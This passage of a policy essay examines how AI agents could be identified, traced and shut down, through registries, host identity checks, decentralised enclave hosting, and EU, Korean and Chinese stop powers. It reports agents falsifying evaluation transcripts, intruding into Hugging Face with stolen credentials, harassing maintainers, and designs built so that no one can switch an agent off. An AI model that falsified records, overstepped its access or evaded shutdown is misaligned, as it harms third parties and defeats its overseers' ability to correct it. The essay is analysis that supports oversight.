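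Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), distinguishes tying an agent to a person or company that can answer for it from certifying something about the agent itself, such as how it behaves or what it may do. A single record can mix these up. If they are kept separate, a site could know that an agent is safe to deal with without knowing who is responsible for it, or the reverse.

An identifier is only as reliable as whoever issues it. A company that sells a ready-made agent can number its customers' agents and record who the customers are. Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent on a rented server is both its operator and its deployer, so they would be vouching for themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had names, which helped them divide up the work. One called itself PHASEONE10841 on their shared message board. But the agents had chosen these names themselves, and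 nobody outside OpenAI could have connected the names to the company.

The records must also be kept where the agent can't alter them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. The falsifications METR saw were all small in scale, but the agents had put a lot of work into them.

### A registry that keeps the name to itself

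An independent registry could solve the problem of operators vouching for themselves. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that twenty-five people from AI companies, universities and standards bodies worked on at a workshop in August 2026. It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which tie an agent to a responsible person without revealing who that person is.

The agent's operator registers it and proves their own identity to the registry. The registry then gives the agent an identifier to show to the sites it visits. "Pairwise" comes from existing login standards, where it means each site receives a different identifier for the same user. The maintenance agent might be number 4417 to the code repository and 9082 to the email company. Only the registry could tell that both numbers belong to the same agent, or name the person responsible for it.

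Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the car's keeper. Unlike a car, which shows everyone the same plate, an agent gives each company a different identifier. This stops companies from combining their records to track an operator online. It also stops them from noticing that an agent suspended by one company for abusive comments is now sending abusive emails through another, unless the registry tells them.

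The registry could also hold a profile of the agent. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to name the operator, list the models the agent uses and any evaluations of them, and state what the agent may do and who approved it. A site could choose to ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A bank would presumably ask for more than a discussion forum would. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts in escrow and disclose them only through legal process, after the agent had caused harm.

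Legal process is slow compared with an agent that posts every half hour. A registry could provide a faster route by forwarding messages. A maintainer would address a complaint to agent number 4417, and the registry would send it to the operator without revealing the operator's name. Shambaugh could have reached MJ Rathbun's operator this way on the first day, when he could only post a public appeal, though the operator might still have ignored him.

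According to Hadfield and colleagues, this system needs no new law or government body, because companies could begin with existing technical standards. That would make it easier to start, but it also means nobody has to join.

### Agents that have no owner

A registry that ties every agent to a person cannot include an agent with no operator. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls such agents "self-sovereign". They would pay for their own computing and move between hosts, so no single person could switch them off. Ball thinks they are bound to appear, though he is unsure how many there will be, and he wants to identify them as well.

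Under Ball's system, an agent that works for somebody would have to be traceable to that person, and everyone it deals with should be able to see whose it is. In the workshop's design, most sites would see only a number. An ownerless agent would have a permanent identifier, which Ball compares to an American's Social Security number. If it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and somebody would freeze its assets. A law-abiding one could go on trading, but Ball would still keep it from buying houses or operating bulldozers. He would not ban ownerless agents outright, because he thinks that would push the law-abiding ones into crime.

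He leaves open whether the blacklist should name individual agents or whole models. If it named models, one agent's crimes could get every ownerless agent that runs on the same model blacklisted, though he says the real threshold would probably be much higher than one. He defends this collective punishment by arguing that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors. If a badly behaved model could get all its ownerless copies banned, these systems would have a reason to make the next model behave better.

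This assumes that AI systems will care what happens to future models, which nobody has shown. A simpler problem with listing by model is that agents don't stick to one. The maintenance agent and MJ Rathbun both used more than one model, and the attack on Hugging Face involved two. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an OpenAI server.

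Ball doesn't claim to have a finished design. He says few people have considered even the basics, doubts that the American government could lead the work, and suggests that a start-up or a non-profit might. His proposal also doesn't explain how an ownerless agent that can replace its model, memory and host would prove that it is the same agent from one year to the next.

### Checks by the host

Every rented server has a customer who pays for it, whether or not anyone has registered the agent. If hosts verified their customers' identities, an investigator who knew where an agent was running could get a name from the host. Banks already verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Ball thinks nobody should be able to get large-scale computing power from Amazon's cloud business through an anonymous account.

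In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The companies would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. A separate part of the rule would require them to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

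The identity checks are based on an executive order from January 2021. The part on AI training is based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to.

Even if it became law, the rule would do little about a misbehaving agent whose operator is American, because its checks cover only foreigners. A rule that covered only large-scale computing, as in Ball's example, would also miss most agent programs. The model needs powerful processors, but the program that calls it can run on a server costing a few dollars a month.

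### Unregistered, stolen, resold and copied

These measures all work best when the operator is honest and fills in the forms. The table shows how they would perform in four harder cases.

| | Agent that never registers | Stolen identity | Resold account | Copied agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier from the deployer | Leaves nothing to look up | Leads to an innocent customer | Leads to the reseller, who may know the customer | A copy elsewhere can drop the identifier or reuse it |
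| Independent registry | Sites can refuse the agent if they can tell it from a person | Leads to an innocent person | Leads to the operator if the agent's registration is up to date | Copies that share a registration lead to the same operator |
| Ball's blacklist | Companies that check identifiers can refuse the agent | May exclude an innocent agent | A buyer could trade on the seller's good record | Listing one agent misses its copies, while listing the model hits others |
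| Check by the host | Finds whoever rents the server | Finds the person whose documents the thief used | Finds the reseller, who has to name the customer | Finds the customer behind each copy, if every host checks |

Agents that never register are the hardest for a registry to deal with, and people who plan to do harm have the most reason not to register theirs. Sites could turn away all unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise them. Perplexity's shopping assistant, for example, presented itself to Amazon as an ordinary browser. To catch an agent that does this, a site would have to ask its human visitors to prove they are human. Ball accepts this, and says that people will need unique identifiers too. Checks by hosts avoid the problem, except when the agent runs on the operator's own computer or with a host that doesn't carry them out.

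Stolen identities were central to the Hugging Face intrusion. The users whose credentials the agents used could have told investigators nothing about OpenAI, but cancelling a stolen credential still shuts out whoever is using it. When Hugging Face revoked its own stolen keys, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access. One assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A registry would need to cancel a stolen identifier just as quickly, and sites would need to check the registry often enough to notice.

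When an account has been resold, an investigator has to ask each company in the chain for the name of the next, and one reseller without records ends the search. An identifier attached to the agent avoids this, provided the reseller passes it on. But someone could sell a registered agent with its identifier. The registry would then list the seller until the buyer updated the record, as happens with second-hand cars.

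An identifier that refers to a single agent is less useful when agents can be copied. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents can be split, cloned or merged, and they want identifiers to track an agent's ancestry. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget introduced itself about ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Blocking the first agent at that point would have achieved very little. Identifying the operator works better here, since all the agents on the board belonged to OpenAI.

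### Anonymity and its limits

People use agents to shop, read and write on their behalf, so a record of an agent's actions also shows what its operator does. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that agent identifiers could expose sensitive information, especially if a central registry holds it. A thief who broke into the registry could learn who was behind every agent in it, and a government might demand the same information. Ball is most concerned about speech, and argues that a society without anonymous speech doesn't have real freedom of expression.

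The workshop's design partly addresses this objection. Using a different number for each site makes it harder for companies to track people, and escrow keeps names secret until an agent has caused harm and somebody has gone through legal process. Ball adds that a site could confirm that a visitor is human without learning which human. People would still have to trust whoever holds the names. Splitting the records between two organisations would help, because a thief or an official would then need both sets, but it would also slow down urgent requests.

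Ball would allow anonymous social-media accounts but not anonymous access to large-scale computing. This distinction is reasonable for most purposes, but it would still allow the maintenance agent to run anonymously, because the agent does its harm by writing and its program needs very little computing power. The same was true of MJ Rathbun. For agents like these, sealing the operator's name seems better than full anonymity or full disclosure. The operator could publish under a pseudonym, and a maintainer with evidence of harassment could ask a court to unseal the name.

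Registration should also be easier for agents that can do less damage. Hadfield and colleagues propose stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials, much as people need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. An agent that only reads public web pages probably would not need an identifier.

### What a name would change

OpenAI could act as soon as it recognised the agents as its own because, as Ball points out, their models had never left its computers. An identifier would have let OpenAI recognise the agents sooner, but its staff would still have had to end the test.

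Finding a name would be less useful for the maintenance agent. If the contributor who opened its accounts had also registered it two years ago, the registry would forward the maintainers' complaints to her, but she has since left the project. If she still reads the messages, she could revoke the agent's two keys, but she couldn't log in to the server. If the forty contributors had registered the agent as a group, the complaints might go to a shared mailbox that each of them expects somebody else to read.

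A registry could guard against outdated entries by making operators renew their registration every few months and prove each time that they can still stop the agent. If nobody renewed it, the agent's identifier would expire, and the code repository could refuse its further comments. But the agent would keep running on its rented server until the host or somebody with the login switched it off.

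## Agents hosted so that no single party can switch them off

A company that rents out a server can switch it off. Operators who don't want anyone to have that power can use decentralised hosting. Enthusiasts claim that even the person who launched an agent hosted this way can't shut it down.

### Contracts, enclaves and rented machines

According to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), the claim that no single party can switch these agents off is based on three technologies: smart contracts, sealed processor enclaves, and networks of machines whose owners earn tokens.

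A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement by each checking every entry. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Once it is there, nobody can alter or delete it, not even its creator, unless the creator built in a way to do so. Every computer on the network repeats the contract's calculations, so running a language model this way is far too expensive. The contract therefore usually handles an agent's money or its rental of machines, while the agent program and the model run elsewhere.

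Agents can run in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the processor that seals off a program and its data. A computer's administrator can normally read anything in its memory, but can't read or change what is in the enclave. If the agent program creates its passwords and the secret keys to its cryptocurrency wallet inside the enclave, the person who launched it may never see them. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program the enclave is running, so that outsiders can check that the program is the published one and has no hidden command for its launcher.

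Somebody still owns the machine that contains the enclave. Networks such as Phala and io.net match computing jobs with machines that many different people own, and pay the owners in tokens. Smart contracts assign the jobs, so no company has to approve the customer. Owners can't see what a sealed job on their machine is. If that machine leaves the network, another can take over the job.

An agent that uses a commercial model still depends on the model's provider, but an open-weight model can run inside the enclave with the agent. Some models no longer come from a single company. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, by Hu and Rong, describes Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained together over the public internet without having to trust one another. The paper also cites the term "No-Off Problem" for the resulting difficulty that no participant can halt a model all of them trained.

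### Sovereignty and hardness

Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* defines "infrastructural sovereignty" as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". This absence results from how the system's infrastructure works, and the term has nothing to do with rights or legitimate authority.

Being hard to shut down is different from being autonomous. A highly capable agent on Amazon's cloud may act for weeks without instructions, but Amazon can shut it down in seconds. A program that follows three fixed rules on a blockchain has almost no autonomy but may be much harder to stop.

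Hu and Rong call the degree of sovereignty in this sense "infrastructural hardness". A system is harder if more machines in more places run it, if it alone holds its keys, if changing its settings takes a vote, if it has its own money, or if nobody can rewrite its code. Earlier choices that are difficult to reverse also add to its hardness. Hu and Rong divide the infrastructure into six layers, and the last column of the table lists who could still interfere at each.

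| Layer | What makes the agent harder to stop | Who can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Data can take many routes | The owners, who are subject to national law |
| Internet protocols | Traffic flows around a blocked route | Internet providers, on their own networks |
| Blockchain | Contracts run as written | A large majority of the computers that maintain the ledger |
| Machine network | Another machine can take over a job | Each owner, for one machine, and whoever maintains the network's software |
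| Enclave | The machine's owner can't read or change the program | The owner, by cutting the power, and the chip maker, by withdrawing its certification |
| Agent | The program holds its own keys and money | Any company whose service the agent needs |

Hu and Rong concede that an agent remains "vulnerable to failures at any layer". This weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because an agent is about as hard to stop as its least replaceable part. For example, spare machines protect an agent against the loss of one machine, but they don't help if the one wallet that pays for them all is empty.

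The word "unilateral" also matters, because people acting together can override even a blockchain. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in a smart contract on Ethereum to take about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. Most of Ethereum's participants then adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which its owners could reclaim it. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. The change took an enormous theft and a month of public argument, so a similar response to an abusive bot is unlikely.

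### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal became famous in 2024 as an AI that had made itself rich. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it by fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model and connected it to an X account, where it posted about a surreal internet religion. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Cryptocurrency traders then created a token, Goatseus Maximus, in response to its posts. The token's market value peaked at about $1 billion, and Truth Terminal's share was worth more than $1 million.

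A person was involved at almost every step. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he chose among the model's possible continuations ("I select branches"). According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, when Andreessen asked for a wallet address, the model invented one, and any money he sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet, connected it to the system and corrected the post.

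Ayrey also kept control of at least some of the money. He later privately sold Truth Terminal's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

Hu and Rong rate Truth Terminal as less sovereign than an agent in an enclave, partly because X could suspend its account. Ayrey could also have stopped it at any time, so its fame is better evidence of how people respond to such an agent than of how hard one is to switch off. It is unclear whether Truth Terminal is still running.

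### Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a more serious attempt to remove human involvement. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala launched it on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in evolution. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied it using four months of posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its core developers.

Each agent ran in an enclave on Phala's network and began by issuing its own token, whose sale paid for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent launched one or more offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token missed that target by a deadline, for example 14 days, the agent was supposed to send any remaining money to a common treasury and delete itself. People could buy the tokens and talk to the agents on X but were not meant to direct them.

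Under the reproduction rule, the original agent produced two offspring, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. A year later, Hu and Rong still called Spore.fun "an operational system", but they based this on their 2025 study, so the original agent may have stopped since.

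The developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to keep out automated traders known as snipers, which bought up new agents' tokens the moment they went on sale and left little for anyone else. Other people found they could insert insults into the agents' memory by repeating them on X until the agents repeated them back. Outsiders who can't reach the enclave can therefore influence what an agent does, but this is a poor way to make it stop.

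Hu and Rong contradict themselves on whether anyone could shut the agents down. They write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers couldn't, but their earlier case study describes a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will. The case study deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system, and the later papers cite it without explaining the change. The hosting also gave the developers unusual power because they came from the company behind the network. Protecting a program from tampering doesn't ensure that its machine stays on, so an agent could still be shut down even if its enclave guarantees "tamper-proof AI operations", as Phala advertises.

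So neither of the best-known examples was an agent that nobody could stop. A better-designed one might come closer.

### Pulling the plug on a sealed machine

The owner of a computer can unplug it without knowing that an agent is running inside its enclave. The agent can then continue only if another machine can recover its memory and keys.

On a large network, it is hard to know which machine to unplug. An owner who gets a complaint about an agent may have no way to check whether their own computer is running it. Attestation, in which an agent proves that nobody has tampered with it, helps a little because the agent has to reveal a fingerprint of its program. The network's maintainers could then write software that refuses jobs with that fingerprint. Somebody could relaunch a slightly altered program with a new fingerprint, but that program might be unable to unlock the original's wallet.

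Hu and Rong point out that chip makers can't access an enclave remotely. But people have reason to trust an attestation only because the chip maker certifies the processor that signed it. The maker can withdraw that certification, as it may when a processor has a serious security flaw. The agent would keep running, but nobody would have reason to trust its attestations, and the network might refuse to give the machine work. Withdrawing certification to stop one agent would hurt every other customer on the same processor, so it is a last resort.

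Sealed environments can also be broken. In October 2025, academic researchers published WireTap, an attack that let them extract a server's secret attestation key when they had physical access to the machine. Anyone who holds such a key can fake a sealed environment and may be able to read data that a program was meant to keep hidden. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who takes the hardware apart, and on a network of strangers' machines, the owner of a machine may be the attacker.

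### Models, money and accounts

An agent has to deal with other companies to do anything outside its enclave. A model provider can cut it off. An open-weight model avoids this, but it needs more expensive hardware and may be less capable.

Money is a better place to intervene, depending on the currency. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin or ether in a wallet, but many agents and traders prefer stablecoins, which are tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each. Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two largest stablecoins, can freeze them at a particular address. Exchanges can also refuse to turn an agent's tokens into ordinary money, though the agent could still spend them with any seller that accepts tokens directly, including to pay for machines on a decentralised network.

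X has leverage over any agent that depends on publicity. Hu and Rong note that it limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, bans "inauthentic" accounts, and requires developer channel users to verify a phone number, which can usually be traced to a person. Losing access to X would probably have put an end to the Spore.fun agents, whose income depended on attracting buyers. Eliza Labs, which makes the software these agents ran on, alleges in an antitrust lawsuit that X was willing to use this leverage. A registrar has similar leverage over an agent that sells through a website, because it can suspend the domain name.

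How much the hosting matters depends on what the agent does. Suppose one of the forty contributors moves the maintenance agent to a decentralised network and gives it an open-weight model. The hosting company can no longer switch the agent off, which had been the quickest way to stop everything at once. This makes little difference to the maintainers, because the code repository can still suspend the agent's account and the email company can still close its mailbox. The agent could then still draft insults, but nobody would receive them.

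An agent that only trades tokens through smart contracts is much harder to restrict or shut down. It needs no mailbox, profile or domain name, and every contract it uses will accept any valid payment it makes.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

The closest legal test of such a contract involved Tornado Cash, a non-AI service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change its central contracts, in a public procedure with more than a thousand participants. Its co-founder Alexey Pertsev went to prison while the code kept running.

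In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Americans could no longer legally use it, even for innocent purposes such as keeping a donation private. Six users, among them Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury.

The sanctions worked better than the "unstoppable" label suggests. Hu and Rong cite research by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that transaction volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied. Circle froze its stablecoins at the sanctioned addresses, and many of the companies that assemble new entries for the Ethereum ledger began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Other companies continued to include them, so the transactions took longer but still went through, and the contracts did not change. The omissions are evidence against the claim in *Sovereign Agents*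 that those who maintain a ledger can't refuse particular transactions without a penalty.

On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets it block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Property is something a person can own, and owning a thing normally includes being able to keep others away from it. Nobody could do that with these contracts, not even the people who wrote them. The judges recognised that this left a gap in the law but said it was up to Congress to fill it.

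The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a district court barred it from enforcing them again. But in August 2025, a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The ruling interprets one statute and applies only to contracts that nobody can change. An agent also includes a machine, a domain name and an X account. These all have owners, and a court could treat them as property in the usual way. The tokens in its wallet are a harder case. A person could own them, but the statute also requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in them, and an ownerless agent is neither. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators wrote the rules for cryptocurrency without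 anticipating software that makes payments with no human involved.

### Can an agent pay its own way?

An agent with no operator has to cover its own costs. Ball calls this the only limit on copying that is inherent to AI, because a large model, unlike most software, costs real money every time it runs. He expects ownerless agents to start with small online jobs, undercut each other until the pay barely covers their costs, and then move to more profitable work, which will sometimes be criminal.

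Ball also cites the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors, who say such an agent would need to decide for itself what to do, find and pay for computing, move between hosts, and adapt its behaviour and tools. He thinks today's leading models "may well possess these capabilities already", but he offers no test results.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced a set of tests of whether AI models can replicate themselves. It found that models could do many of the separate steps, including renting computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a deployment going for long. It judged that they did not then pose a credible threat of spreading by themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

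This is rapid progress, and later models probably do better. But the tests use simplified tasks in controlled environments, without hosts that become suspicious or banks that ask questions. An agent would also have to complete all the steps in a row and then stay solvent for a year, which is much harder than succeeding at most of them separately.

There is less evidence from the open market, and it reflects less well on the agents. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks in which agents from a company called iLands asked for work or money. One agent, named Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. The emails described the agents' budgets as a matter of survival, and Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

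These agents aren't ownerless, since iLands runs the platform and presumably decides what happens when a budget runs out. Someone at the company may also have thought up the pleas as marketing. Still, the pleas suggest that it is hard for an agent to earn money honestly when anyone can get similar work from a chatbot for free. Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents did much better, but they were selling novelty and speculation, which few later agents will be able to count on.

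### Whether to ban them

Ball thinks ownerless agents are inevitable. The abilities they need are mostly the ones that make agents useful to paying customers, so companies will keep developing them. Training models not to seek independence may help, but nobody can make every AI company do it. Ball also says he has met several people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of ownerless agents, either as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous.

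He therefore argues against a full ban on agents without owners, because it would leave even the harmless ones no way to support themselves except crime. He compares this to the war on drugs, which made the drug trade more violent without ending it. He would rather rely on identifiers and asset freezes.

The opposing view is that nobody should be allowed to launch an agent that can't be stopped. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Beijing that comes close to this, saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *ode to tunnel vision*, a forum post about decentralised agents, quotes an estimate that the agents' tokens were worth $10 billion in total by December 2024 and expresses alarm that an industry built on "commercializing rogue AI" had attracted so little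 notice.

The main argument for prohibiting agents without an off switch is that any agent may have a fault that nobody noticed beforehand, as MJ Rathbun's operator discovered. That operator could at least delete the server, but somebody who launches one of these agents gives up the chance to correct the fault and leaves strangers to bear the consequences. No legitimate purpose seems to require this. An operator who worries about a host reading private data can use an enclave and still keep the power to shut the agent down.

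Ball's comparison with drugs does not answer this argument, because it concerns agents that already exist. Whether a running agent can find legal work may affect what it does next, but a law against launching one applies earlier, to an identifiable person with assets and other things to lose. The wealthy enthusiasts he describes seem like people such a law could deter. Ball sees a chance that deliberately releasing these agents will one day be a crime. Some people would still do it, but that is a weak objection to a ban, since people also commit arson despite the laws against it.

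The best reply on Ball's side is that a prohibition would miss the most dangerous cases. A careful person can launch an agent anonymously or from a country without such a law, and nobody launches an agent that escapes from a company's test. Convicting the person responsible also wouldn't stop the agent, just as it didn't stop Tornado Cash.

A ban on unstoppable agents would also be difficult to define. Some agents are harder to stop than others, but hardly any are impossible to stop, so a defendant could always point to somebody who might have shut the agent down. If legislators worded the ban more broadly to prevent this defence, it could cover ordinary smart contracts, or the enclaves in which hospitals process patients' records.

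A narrower rule would avoid much of this by requiring anyone who launches a self-operating agent to keep a working way to stop it and to show on request that it works. A court could test compliance by asking for a demonstration, without having to decide how decentralised the hosting was. Enclaves and blockchains would remain legal. The stop key would be worth stealing, but the launcher could divide it among several people so that none of them could use it alone.

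Hu and Rong would put the constraints in the infrastructure instead, because they doubt that laws addressed to people can govern a system with nobody in charge. For example, a hosting network could limit how much computing each agent may use or require it to disclose information. They add that the rules would need to be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and to prevent whoever writes them from dominating everyone else. However, whoever launches an agent would choose a network without such limits. If the larger networks adopted them, though, an ownerless agent would have fewer machines to choose from and would probably pay more for them.

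Requiring people who launch agents to include an off switch is compatible with most of what Ball proposes. They could be punished for leaving it out, while agents that are already outside anyone's control, or that escaped without anyone launching them, could still trade legally under an identifier. That would keep the incentive he cares about without giving the enthusiasts he has met permission to launch agents that can't be switched off.

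## What regulators and courts can order now

To stop an agent, an official needs a law that covers the situation and someone bound by that law who can carry out the order. If the agent runs on a rented server, the most useful order is usually one to the host, which can switch off the server. Very few laws written for AI mention hosts.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI content. Only the AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system that is already running. None of the forty mentions the servers that agent programs run on.

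The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires stopping a system. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28. He also left out measures against a single user, because they leave the system running for everyone else. That makes sense in a study of how to stop AI systems, but somebody trying to stop one agent would want such measures.

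The table shows the main powers outside the United States. It includes the EU's Digital Services Act, a general law on online services that is not among Perez's forty.

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it reach a host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 26(5) | A business using a high-risk system | The business has reason to think the system presents a risk | No |
| AI Act, article 79 | Makers, sellers and business users of an AI system | An authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Not if it only rents out the server |
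| AI Act, article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission considers it necessary | No |
| Digital Services Act | Hosts and online platforms | An order or notice about illegal content | Yes, for what it stores |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Developers, users and service providers | Imminent harm to life or body | Not by name |
| China's 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI services | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one | No |
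| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers | A serious incident | Not by name |

### The AI Act's stop button

Most of the AI Act's rules on stopping AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that fixes code and posts on other people's projects probably isn't high-risk.

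For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it professionally. Under article 14, the provider must build in a stop button or something similar for the deployer's staff. No public authority has the power to press it or order anyone else to. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority.

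Companies therefore decide for themselves whether they have to stop. Deployers are especially poorly placed to judge, because they check the system against the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Article 79 lets national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, act against risky AI systems that break the Act. An authority that finds such a breach can give the companies responsible at most fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. Recall includes disabling a system already in use. If the companies don't act, the authority can impose restrictions itself. The Act's list of responsible companies includes makers, importers, distributors and professional users, but not a firm that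 only rents them a server. Fifteen working days is three weeks, in which an agent that posts every half hour could post about a thousand more batches of comments.

The duty to act can move to a company that is less able to stop the system. Suppose a recruitment agency takes a general-purpose office agent, which runs on its maker's servers, and sets it to rank job applicants. Employment is one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, so under article 25 the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed what the agent is for. The agency then has to disable the agent if something goes wrong, although the maker still controls the servers. The maker owes the agency information and "reasonably expected technical access", but Perez notes that under the Act this help is mainly for proving that the system meets the rules. The maker owes even less if it had clearly said that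 customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The two companies could agree in their contract on who would switch the agent off, and the agency would be wise to insist on this.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities have had their article 79 powers since August 2026, but they can use them only against systems that break the Act, and far fewer requirements apply until the high-risk rules take effect.

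The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build their products on. Under article 93 of the Act, it can require a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot order any action itself.

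An agent built on such a model may come under both the AI Office and a national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay intervention and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise they would need. Even if the Commission acted quickly, its order would cut off every customer of the model to stop one agent.

### Orders and notices to hosts

The Digital Services Act has no rules specific to AI agents, but it covers cloud and web-hosting companies as well as social networks and code repositories. The power to order something taken offline has to come from other European or national law, but the Act sets out what such an order must contain, including the legal basis, the reasons and enough detail for the company to find the illegal material. The company must then tell the authority what it has done. Authorities can also order the company to hand over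 information it already holds about a particular customer, which could help an investigator identify who is renting a server.

The Act leaves national courts free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement, even when the host is not liable for it. This is probably the most direct legal route in Europe to switching off an agent's server. But the court has to find an infringement under another law, and the claimant has to know which host to name.

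Anyone can send a host a notice about illegal content without going to court. A precise notice may cause the host to lose its exemption from liability, because the host then knows about the content. Online platforms above a certain size must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. They must stop handling notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, which gives some protection against competitors who try to get a useful agent banned.

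A host that suspends a customer for illegal content or for breaking its terms must normally tell the customer what facts and what law or contract term it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Anthropic's notice to Belo would fall short of this standard because it did not name the rule that the firm had broken. However, the Act may not apply, because Belo is Argentine and it is unclear whether a model supplier counts as a hosting service.

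These rules would help the maintainers more against the code repository than against the company that rents out the agent's server. The comments are stored on the repository, so a notice to the server company would not identify anything illegal on its machines. Many hostile comments are also legal. The post accusing a maintainer by name might be defamatory, but the repository's staff could hardly know without checking whether the accusations were true. The repository could therefore reasonably deny that the post was manifestly illegal.

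### Korea, China, Vietnam and Singapore

Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask people who develop or use the technology, or who provide services with it, to carry out an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. "Use" seems broad enough to include an agent's operator, but a host could argue that it isn't covered because it only rents out machines.

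But the law doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend one, so an agency could order a shutdown that the recipient can't carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no agency in charge. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation. Its only reference to the older law's emergency shutdown is in a provision funding research into how to implement such shutdowns.

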